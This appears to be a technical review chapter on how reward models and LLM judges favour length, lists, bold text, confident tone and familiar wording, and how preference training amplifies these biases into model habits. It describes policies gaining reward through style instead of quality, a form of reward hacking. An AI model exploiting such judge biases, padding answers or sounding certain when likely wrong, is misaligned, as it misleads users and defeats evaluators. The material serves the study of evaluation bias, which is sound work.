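Some benchmarks test whether a judge still prefers the correct answer when the wrong one has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how RM-Bench does this for reward models. Each right and wrong answer is written in three forms: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The right answer has the more elaborate form in the easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in the hard pairs. A model that judges only content should do equally well on both.

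*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test five reward models. Four were recent and ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for such models. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each school mathematics problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171, then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words. The first two columns below give the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The last column comes from a separate test of hedging.

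| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Loss of accuracy from hedging (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length. It looked accurate only when the right answer was much longer. The four newer models, by contrast, did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Alternatively, Llama 3.1 8B may have introduced mistakes when it expanded the answers, which would justify some of the lower scores.

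Across the ordinary answers in RewardBench 2, all five models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between score and length from 0.27 to 0.61. A reward model can therefore favour long answers in general and still penalise a padded solution to a mathematics problem. The correlations alone would not have revealed that penalty.

Prompted judges differ in the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on answers expanded with filler. Three, including Llama, preferred the longer version, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When comparing a complete answer with a truncated one, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so Claude and GPT-4o could evidently tell useful length from padding.

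To test hedging, Fein and colleagues used four sets of questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. They accept that a judge may prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one. But it should rank both above any wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one.

The reward models did not follow this order. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork Llama 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one on only 26.5% of the mathematics questions, and on 66.8% of the factual questions in PlausibleQA. The models also usually preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, although the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version on PlausibleQA.

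In these tests the judge penalised a hedge more heavily than an error. Training a policy on such a score would favour answers that sound certain even when they are likely to be wrong. However, the hedge tested was a single, rather blunt phrase at the start of a one-sentence answer, and the judge might penalise a hedge less inside a longer explanation.

Confidence labels gave a similar result. Fein and colleagues added low, medium or high confidence labels to each correct answer and recorded which one each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would favour high confidence on questions it could answer and low confidence on the others. The rank correlation between the preferred label and the model's success on the question was 0.35 at best and close to zero for DeBERTa.

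An assertive tone also affects how many factual errors people perceive, according to an experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that varied the assertiveness of language models' outputs. In the earlier study where raters had a reference answer, hedging made almost no difference. People may rely on tone mainly when they cannot easily check the facts.

### Citations the judge cannot open

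A language model that grades an answer from its text alone cannot check whether the sources support it. Hou and colleagues gave the comparisons that human researchers had judged (see the previous section) to four models that could not open the sources: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B.

On the larger collection, all four models favoured answers that cited a greater variety of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with a rise of 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, compared with 1.8 points when the researchers judged. The same increase in the total number of citations was associated with a fall of 12.8 points for Skywork-Critic and 2.1 for Llama, and had no clear association for Gemma or Qwen.

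The models' preferences for length also differed, and people's preferences varied between the two collections. On the smaller collection of 169 comparisons, Llama, Gemma and Qwen favored longer answers by 5.9 to 11.2 points per standard deviation of length, but Skywork-Critic, the only model trained specifically as a judge, did not. People favored them by 21.4 points, more than any model did. On the larger collection, people showed no reliable preference for length, so the claim that models favor length more than people do holds only there. Adding an instruction against length bias to the prompt left at least 97% of the models' verdicts unchanged.

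These are all correlations, but Hou and colleagues also ran a controlled test on the smaller collection. They changed only the reference list of one answer in each pair. Shuffling the words in the titles, or replacing the years with wrong ones, lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses among the references, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for only two of the four judges. Yet the wrong address may be the more serious fault for a reader who wants to check a claim.

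All four judge models penalised references with incorrect past years more than references dated in the future, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a future date is obviously wrong. This is difficult to explain as fact-checking. The models notice changes in a reference list but don't reliably judge how serious they are.

### How often and how much

Many of these results are percentages of pairs, which do not measure the size of a preference. A reward model that adds a hundredth of a point for bold text will choose the bold version of two otherwise identical answers every time, and so will one that adds three points. In ordinary comparisons, where answers also differ in quality, a hundredth of a point would hardly matter, but three points would decide many verdicts.

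The strength of a judge's style preference is easier to gauge when style competes with quality. Zhang and colleagues describe two cases in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then preferred A once it had extra formatting. In one case, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers gave 148.51 metres, and B set out the mathematics more formally. Adding bold text to A reversed the verdict, but the original difference in quality was small. The hedging test is stronger evidence because a change of tone often outweighed the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

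None of these measurements involved training a policy on the judge's score. Training amplifies only what the starting model already produces, so a judge's preference for lists or bold text, which are common in models' answers, is likely to affect the trained policy more than a preference for emojis.

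## How training turns a judge's preference into a model's habit

A judge's slight preference for lists matters little unless training makes the model write lists more often. The formula for the ideal policy shows how training can enlarge such a preference. Since 2023, several experiments have trained models against judges whose preferences the researchers had measured or planted. Some also compare models before and after training, or look for the same habits in released models, which is weaker evidence about the cause.

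### From a small bonus to a common habit

Suppose that a judge's score has two parts,

r = q + b·s,

where q is the quality of the answer, s is 1 if the answer contains a list and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the bonus for the list. The ideal policy is then

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(q/β) · exp(b·s/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this solution as tilting the starting model towards high-reward answers.

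Suppose also that the starting model's good and bad answers are equally likely to contain a list. The two exponential factors then act separately. The first favours better answers and leaves the share of lists unchanged, while the second multiplies the odds of a list by exp(b/β). If 30% of the starting model's answers contain a list and b/β is 2, the new share is

0.3e² / (0.3e² + 0.7) ≈ 0.76.

Lists have gone from 30% to 76% of answers. Average quality is exactly what it would have been with no bonus, but the average score is 0.46b higher.

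A barely detectable preference is enough to produce a bonus of this size. If β is 0.1, as in some of the experiments below, b is 0.2. If people chose the version with a list in 55% of otherwise identical pairs, a reward model fitted to their choices would have this bonus, because a 55% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0.2. A test on 200 such pairs could easily fail to detect this preference. The KL penalty is too small to prevent the change. Raising the share of answers with lists from 30% to 76% adds about 0.45 to the divergence, which lowers the training objective by 0.045 at this β, while the extra lists raise it by 0.092.

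Random mistakes by raters have no such effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the effect of independent errors shrinks as comparisons accumulate, whereas a systematic shift in raters' choices can persist, enter the reward model and change how likely the trained policy is to give different answers. The formula gives the direction of the change, but the size of the change depends on the whole range of answers a model produces, so researchers have to measure it.

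### When a model learns style before quality

Zhang and colleagues argue that models exploit formatting because it is much easier to change than content. The formula suggests that this holds only under certain conditions. Shapira and colleagues show that when optimisation is just beginning and still very weak, the frequency of a behaviour changes according to its covariance with the reward, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across the starting model's answers. In the list example, extra lists raise the score at a rate of b²p(1 − p) as optimisation strengthens, where p is the current share of answers with a list. Better answers raise it at a rate equal to the variance of q.

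With b at 0.2 and p at 0.3, the rate for lists is 0.0084. Suppose a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one. If the model solves a problem half the time, the variance of q is 0.25, so quality contributes about 30 times as much as lists. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the variance is about 0.001, and lists contribute about eight times as much as quality. If every sampled answer is wrong in the same way, only the style varies, so training can raise the score only by changing the style. GRPO can make this worse because it rescales the scores within each group.

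The model should therefore learn quality before style when it already finds good answers fairly often and the judge can recognise them, and style before quality when the problem is too hard for the model or the judge. A judge who cannot tell right from wrong gives right and wrong answers the same q. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the limiting case: if the judge's score and the true value have zero or negative covariance, stronger optimisation keeps raising the score while the true value stalls or falls.

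This calculation treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, which probably favours style. A habit of writing lists can raise the score on thousands of unrelated prompts, whereas learning a fact about tax law doesn't help with a question about chemistry. But some improvements in substance also carry over across prompts, such as answering the question the user asked.

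Rewarding a simple feature also has less effect once most answers have it. When 95% of answers already contain a list, the same bonus can add only four percentage points, and any further gain has to come from something else. Length and the number of headings have no such obvious limit.

### When length was most of the gain

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, with preferences based on website users' upvotes. RLCD is synthetic. Its developers prompted a language model to write both good replies and bad ones, such as unhelpful replies, and treated the good ones as preferred.

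The trained models wrote longer answers on all three collections. To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. The table also gives win rates against the starting model, judged by a set of prompted OpenAI models instead of people.

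| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
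| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, trained answers scored hardly any higher than earlier answers of the same length. The 2% is rough because so few answers fell into the same length band before and after training. In a second run with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. These comparisons are also correlational, and the other 98% of the WebGPT gain may not all come from padding.

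In a stronger test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/target − 1|, which depends only on an answer's length and is highest when that length equals the target. The resulting models won almost exactly as often as those trained on the full reward model. Because the researchers chose the reward, the result shows that rewarding length caused win rates to rise.

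The judges may not have been responding to length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the untrained model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of its comparisons, while the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Removing the penalty lowered the win rate to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, which fits that explanation. But the simulated judges may have been biased towards length, so we can't tell from their verdicts how much the answers improved.

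Much of the amplification happened before the policy was trained. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 56% of the preference labels in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at an average of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The reward models had low confidence on most of their training pairs. On the few where they had high confidence, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when it was the wrong choice.

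The Stack results suggest that a model learns other features when it has little to gain from writing more. The starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, and features other than length accounted for about half the improvement. The researchers then rebalanced the Stack preferences so that shorter answers won as often as longer ones. The correlation between reward and length almost vanished, and the new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model, averaging 148 tokens. The simulated judges preferred the new policy to the one from ordinary training 57% of the time. The same rebalancing failed on RLCD, where the correlation stayed at 0.62 and the new policy won only 44% of the time.

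These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small and early, and the WebGPT reward model matched people's choices only 61.5% of the time. Researchers later found other exploitable features, such as bold text and lists, and found that corrections for length can go too far. For example, Fein and colleagues saw newer reward models penalise verbose correct solutions in mathematics. A developer today can't assume that length explains most of a model's gain, or even that the reward model favours length on every task.

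### Planting a preference for lists

Singhal and colleagues studied a preference that was already in the data, but Zhang and colleagues planted one, which makes the cause easier to identify. From UltraFeedback, they kept pairs with a clear difference in GPT-4's scores and deleted the samples that contained the format under study. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one was a copy without it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 similar pairs for each format.

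| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers the version with a list | Prefers the version with bold |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

Adding 0.7% biased pairs to the dataset raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Even 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, produced most of this increase.

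Just 500 pairs were enough, probably because nothing else in the data favored or penalized lists, and in each added pair the list was the only difference that could explain the label. The same number might matter less in ordinary data, where lists appear in both chosen and rejected answers. The test pairs also came from the same deletion procedure as the added ones, which may have made the preference easier to detect.

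The researchers next trained four policies, each with a different one of these reward models: one without added pairs, one biased towards lists, one towards bold, and one towards both. For each of 59,000 prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers, and the reward model selected the best and worst as a pair for DPO. All four trained policies used more bold text and more lists than the starting model, which already used both often. Bold text increased more when the reward model was biased towards it. The reward models differed only in the added pairs, so those pairs caused the larger increase.

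The increase under the unmodified reward model is harder to explain, since that model had shown no preference for lists when the content stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues take the increase as evidence that deleting formatted examples doesn't solve the problem. But the starting model's better answers may have contained more lists. If longer answers also tend to contain more lists, a preference for length would have the same effect.

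Best-of-n gave a similar but smaller result. With a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The same reward model had scored the bold version higher in 83% of the edited pairs and the list version higher in 80%. Real candidates also differ in content, so formatting decided fewer of the choices.

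To see whether repeated training strengthens the habit, the researchers switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating written examples. This version used bold in fewer than 1% of its answers. They trained it with offline DPO, which collects all its pairs from the starting model, and with two online methods, PPO and three rounds of DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. The last two rows of the table are other groups' models, trained from the same starting point without the planted pairs. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. The AlpacaEval win rates are corrected for length.

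| Model | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |
| RLHFlow, repeated DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1 | 30.9 | 64.0 |
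| OpenRLHF, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1 | 30.6 | 67.7 |

After one round on 20,000 prompts, the online DPO model was about as biased as the offline model trained on 60,000, and it became more biased in later rounds. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that the researchers replaced the reference model π0 with the latest policy after each round, so the KL penalty no longer pulled the model back toward the original. In the ideal case, three rounds multiply the odds of a list by exp(3b/β), which would raise the probability in the earlier example from 30% to over 99%, compared with 76% after one round.

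The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online learning, because the runs also differed in other ways. For example, the PPO run began with a KL penalty weight of 0.01, a tenth of the one used for DPO. The planted pairs were not necessary, since the other groups' models show that ordinary reward models can lead to similar amounts of formatting. Nor can we assume that every kind of repeated training has this effect. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that one form of repeated fine-tuning rarely strengthened a model's traits, though it describes repeated preference optimisation as a plausible way to do so.

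In the three-round run, the AlpacaEval win rate tripled while the scores on MATH and HumanEval hardly changed. A model that had mostly learned presentation would produce this pattern, but so could one that had become much better at following everyday requests without improving at mathematics or programming. Even with the length correction, the judge can still reward bold text and lists.

### Training on a judge that prefers short answers

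Training can also shorten answers if the judge prefers shorter ones. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make the Chinese prose of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sound less like AI writing. Training on speech-related signals didn't help. Qian then asked GLM-5.3-Flash, a larger language model, to compare pairs of short essays, and trained the Qwen3 model on its choices using DPO, without a reward model. Qian kept only the pairs for which GLM-5.3-Flash chose the same essay when their order was swapped.

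After training on 89 pairs, the new model won 18 of 24 comparisons with the old one, tied four and lost two, a win rate of 83% with ties counted as half. A measure of repeated text fell from 0.114 to zero, and a measure of how conversational the prose sounded rose from 2.06 to 3.67. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 49.8% to 49.0%.

When Qian increased the data to 240 pairs and trained for longer, the median essay length fell to 75 characters, from 237 for the untrained model, although the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the training pairs, and DPO taught the model to write short essays consistently. Training on pairs whose essays differed by no more than 30 characters still shortened the output. Qian's explanation is that conversational Chinese tends to be brief, so the model could still learn brevity from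 the preferred style.

The study provides causal evidence that training on a judge's labels changed the model's style, though a model trained on shuffled labels would have been a useful control. It covers one judge and one kind of essay, and the 24 comparisons came from only eight prompts. The judge that supplied the labels also decided the win rate. Part of the improvement was probably real, since few readers would want the repeated passages back. The collapse in length is the clearer example of a preference taken too far, because it broke an explicit instruction.

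### Habits in commercial models

Outsiders can rarely inspect the rewards that commercial developers use, but OpenAI has traced one of its models' habits to a reward signal. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. The reward signal, which was for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, accidentally gave higher rewards to metaphors about such creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the other modes. According to The Decoder, a feedback loop in training then spread the habit beyond the Nerdy mode.

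In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI says it removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and mentions of creatures rose again even though that model never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's causal account rests on records that outsiders don't have. Goblins were also easy to notice, and a slight excess of summaries or reassuring openings might have gone unexamined.

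Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, looked for a broader change in style. They gave the same openings from human essays, stories, news articles, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts to pretrained models and to their post-trained versions, which had been through all the later training stages. They kept only continuations close in length to the human original. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 9.2% of the pretrained models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. The post-trained models' text also shared fewer and shorter word sequences with a large collection of text from before 2023.

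Some of this gap comes from the prompts. The pretrained models received plain text to continue, while the post-trained ones received an instruction in their usual chat format. When Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same plain text, post-training still raised the detection rate by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. This is good evidence that post-training as a whole causes the detection rate to rise.

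The study shows much less about the effect of judges, because post-training includes imitation of written examples as well as preference training, and the researchers say they can't attribute the change to either one. Their analysis by stage suggests that the most consistent part of the AI-like style appears during supervised fine-tuning, before any judge has compared answers. The balance may vary by model. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's output more than DPO did, while DPO had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter version.

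The phrase "rather than" is a more specific example. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted how often it appears in language processing papers. It appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in 1,821 papers from 2026. When they asked GPT-6-sol to write papers from real titles and abstracts, it used the phrase about twice per thousand words. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used it no more often than human authors did in 2019.

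The researchers then examined four collections of preference data, controlling for length. In the two judged by people, answers containing "rather than" had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being chosen. In the two judged by GPT-4 models, the figures were 1.09 and 0.99. If the 1.24 came entirely from a bonus for the phrase, that bonus would be log 1.24, or about 0.2, as in the list example. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of using the phrase by more than eight. But this is only a correlation, and answers with the phrase may have been better in other ways.

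An experiment on reward models gives stronger evidence of a cause. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from the papers and replaced each "rather than" clause with one of about the same length that drew no contrast. Four open reward models scored the original higher in 67% to 71% of cases, by an average of 0.26 to 1.13 points. The replacement also changed what the sentence said, so the scores may reflect the clause's content as well as the contrast.

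The most direct test of training found no amplification. Zamaraeva and colleagues had Tülu 3 8B write papers after each stage of its training. The phrase appeared in 14 of 91 papers after supervised fine-tuning, 18 after DPO and 16 after the final reinforcement learning stage, and its rate per thousand words did not rise overall. The test could have missed a small effect, because the papers were short and the preference data for this model favoured the phrase only weakly (the figure of 1.09 above). Still, the study shows only a correlation between preference data and a habit of newer commercial models. It does not show that preference training caused the habit.

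Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that pairwise judging misses the harm done by repetition. A judge who compares two short answers may take a phrase such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" as a sign of care, but never sees the same construction eight times in one paper. Two of the researchers labelled uses of "rather than" without knowing which year's papers they came from. Each found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, though they seldom agreed on which ones. They estimated that about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that would annoy a given reader.

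## When the judge favours its own kind of writing

A judge that favours lists can teach a policy to write lists, even if the judge doesn't write that way itself. A stronger claim is that when the judge is a language model, the policy comes to write like that model. Developers often use one model to grade another, so the style of a few popular judges could spread widely.

The claim requires three things. The judge must favour answers in its own style by more than their quality warrants. The training signal must carry that preference, including when developers fit a reward model to the judge's verdicts. And the policy must actually move towards the judge's style.

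To see what would follow, suppose the judge adds a bonus for text it would be likely to write itself:

r = q + c·log P_J(y),

where q is quality, P_J(y) is the probability that the judge would produce answer y, and c is the strength of the preference. The ideal policy from the earlier sections becomes

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(q/β) · P_J(y)^(c/β).

Suppose two wordings are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, but the judge would write the first twice as often as the second. With c at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the judge would pick the first in only 53% of comparisons. The ideal policy would write the first wording 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the judge. This kind of preference could therefore make the policy more predictable than the judge.

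### Familiarity as the cause of self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing, or that of related models, higher than other judges or people do. Judges usually don't know who wrote an answer, so something in the text must prompt the preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that judges favour familiar text, and that a model's own answers are familiar to it because it can easily predict them.

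Perplexity measures how familiar a text is to a model. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the model's average negative log-likelihood over the text. The model reads the text one token at a time, and a program records the probability the model gave to each next token. If that probability was always one in four, the perplexity is 4. Perfectly predictable text has a perplexity of 1, and lower values mean more familiar text.

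Wataoka and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of answers from Arena that people had already voted on. Six open models, including Vicuna and Koala, judged the pairs. The researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared the models' choices in each group with people's. Most of the models favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge or another model had written the lower-perplexity answer. Newer Llama models also responded to perplexity more than people did.

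This supports familiarity over authorship as the explanation, but it is a correlation. Answers in the same perplexity group can differ in length and other ways. The researchers also couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score in the study, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lists other explanations. A model's answers may be better, or the model may recognise them as its own. It may also consider a certain style good and therefore write that way itself, "much as a human might emulate an admired author". *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* supports the recognition explanation. When models were fine-tuned to be better or worse at recognising their own text, their self-preference rose or fell accordingly. For some models and datasets, swapping the labels that named each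 text's source also reversed the preference.

If a judge favours familiar text or a particular style, a policy can gain by writing that way. A preference that depends on a label naming the author would not teach the policy anything about style, because answers in training normally carry no such label.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A model that often picks its own answers may do so because they are better. Wataoka and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with people's votes. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. People preferred the other model's answer in 278, and GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. The study measures self-preference as the difference between the two rates, 0.520.

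The same counts are also consistent with a much weaker bias. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 90% of these comparisons, and people chose it in 88%. A judge that picked GPT-4's answer 90% of the time without reading anything would score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on this measure. A judge can therefore score high without favouring its own text if one side wins most of the comparisons and the judge sometimes disagrees with individual voters.

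Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed comparing a judge with a better reference. If δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own, then the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). Chen and colleagues subtract the second from the first and average over prompts:

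DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

They estimated the unbiased rate by taking a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they call the gold judgement. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold judgement gave them 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers, although comparing the two models' ratings alone would suggest that it favoured itself. In a check on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the gold judgement matched a human verdict 74% of the time.

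The researchers then tested whether style was responsible. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold judges for this test. Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Training two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both, as one would expect if the training made their styles more alike.

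However, a high DBG score can result from poor judging rather than bias. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 10% of the time but it judges at random, it will pick them 50% of the time and its DBG score will be 40 points. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points when paired with Llama 3.1 70B, which may mostly reflect an inability to judge. Some of Llama 3.1 8B's measured bias may have the same source. If so, restyling could have lowered the score partly by making the two answers more equal in quality, so the drop of about 60% is not a reliable estimate of how much self-preference comes from style.

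Comparing only answers of similar quality avoids this problem, because a judge that picks at random would then choose its own answer half the time, as it should. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 questions. They then paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They kept only judges that chose the better answer in at least 80% of clear-cut cases. To remove the effect of a judge's general tastes, they subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that did not include its own answers.

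They found that more capable models were not reliably less biased, and some were more biased. Chen and colleagues had found that larger models showed less self-preference, but random choices by the smaller models could partly explain that result. However, the answers were only roughly matched in quality. The two scorers' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap within which answers counted as equal.

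*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Human annotators compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and twelve language models judged the same pairs in both orders. When a judge or a related model had written one of the answers, the researchers compared the judge's support for that answer with the support it received from the annotators and the control judges.

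The comparison needs control judges because language models share some preferences that people lack. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 against 0.28). If we compared each judge only with people, we would mistake these shared preferences for a preference for its own model family.

Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and writer showed self-preference, ranging from 5.2 percentage points to 11.0 for GPT-5 judging GPT-4's answers. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2, so belonging to the same model family doesn't alone predict whether a judge will favour a writer. Self-preference averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety, where people called 95% of comparisons a tie.

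This is better evidence than a raw win rate, and it suggests that self-preference is common but modest. It does not isolate the cause, because the answers differed in content as well as style. Only one annotator labelled each pair before a second person reviewed it, so some of the disagreement with the human labels may be noise.

### Traces of other models in reward scores

If developers use a judge's verdicts directly as rewards, its self-preference carries over into training. If they fit a reward model instead, that model can learn the preference only from the text. Fein and colleagues looked for signs of this in the five reward models they had tested for length and hedging, by checking whether each model gives higher or lower scores to text that a particular language model would be unusually likely to write.

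They began with the log-likelihood of an answer y to a prompt x under a model m, divided by the answer's length in bytes:

s_m = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y).

Dividing by bytes makes the figures comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. But a high s_m does not mean that the answer sounds like m in particular, since every model finds stock phrases likely. Fein and colleagues therefore subtracted the median for the other models in a panel:

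Δs_m = s_m − median of s_p over the other models p.

If m scores an answer at −0.50 per byte and the median of the others is −0.58, then Δs_m is +0.08, and the answer is more natural for m than for the rest. The last step was to calculate the rank correlation between Δs_m and the reward. A positive correlation means the reward model tends to give higher scores to text that sounds like m, and a negative one means it tends to give such text lower scores.

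The panel had ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and the 4,800 answers came from 24 models. The average absolute correlation for each reward model was between 0.08 and 0.12. Every reward model also had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with individual language models. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in reward ranks associated with the style measure, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest individual cases.

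Averaging absolute values always gives a positive number, but with 4,800 independent answers, noise alone would produce only about 0.01. The effect is therefore probably real, and it persisted when the researchers changed the panel or the method of averaging. It is less clear what the effect means, because the correlation pools answers to different prompts, while reward models learn only to compare answers to the same prompt. If some kinds of prompt get high scores and also suit one model's writing, a correlation would appear without any preference for style. The measure also does not control for the quality of the answers.

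The results also don't show that a reward model favours the language model it was built from. Style raised some scores and lowered others, and the averages include only the size of the effect, not its direction. But Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own lineage slightly higher. The same work found that reinforcement learning worked better when the policy and reward model shared a base model, which might partly reflect a shared style.

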